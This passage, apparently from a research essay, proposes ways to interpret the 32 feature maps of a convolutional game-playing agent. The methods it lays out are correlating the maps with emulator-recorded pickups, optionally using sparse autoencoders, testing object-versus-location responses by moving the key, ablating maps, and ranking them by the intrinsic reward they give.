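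Most of this method would work on a convolutional game agent, and parts would be easier. The emulator's memory records when the explorer picks up an object, enters a room or loses a life, so researchers wouldn't need to infer these events from his path. The sword agent has only 32 feature maps, and each can be summarized by its mean activation in each frame. A program could score all 32 maps against every pickup in a few hundred episodes, then apply Ahmed and colleagues' precision test to new episodes.

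*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to image networks. A researcher could optionally train one on the 32 activations at each position of the sword agent's grid, which might help if a map responds to several things. But the agent's intrinsic reward depends on the original maps, so the sub-controller was never rewarded for changing an autoencoder feature.

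The analysis would need to distinguish objects from places, because the key in the first room is always in the same spot. A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere on the screen, so a map is less likely than a robot's action expert to be tied to a coordinate. It could still respond to the scenery around the key, and the later layers could learn a fixed route. Moving the key in the emulator would test both possibilities. Silencing a map should also come with Jin and colleagues' comparison: if silencing the sword map also makes the explorer worse at fetching keys, "sword" is too narrow a name.

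The sword agent also allows a measurement that the robot policies don't, because its design specifies what each subgoal rewards. A researcher could score each feature map by the intrinsic reward it would give at each step, instead of by its activation. Ranking the maps by this score around each pickup would show which ones reward the sub-controller for taking a sword.
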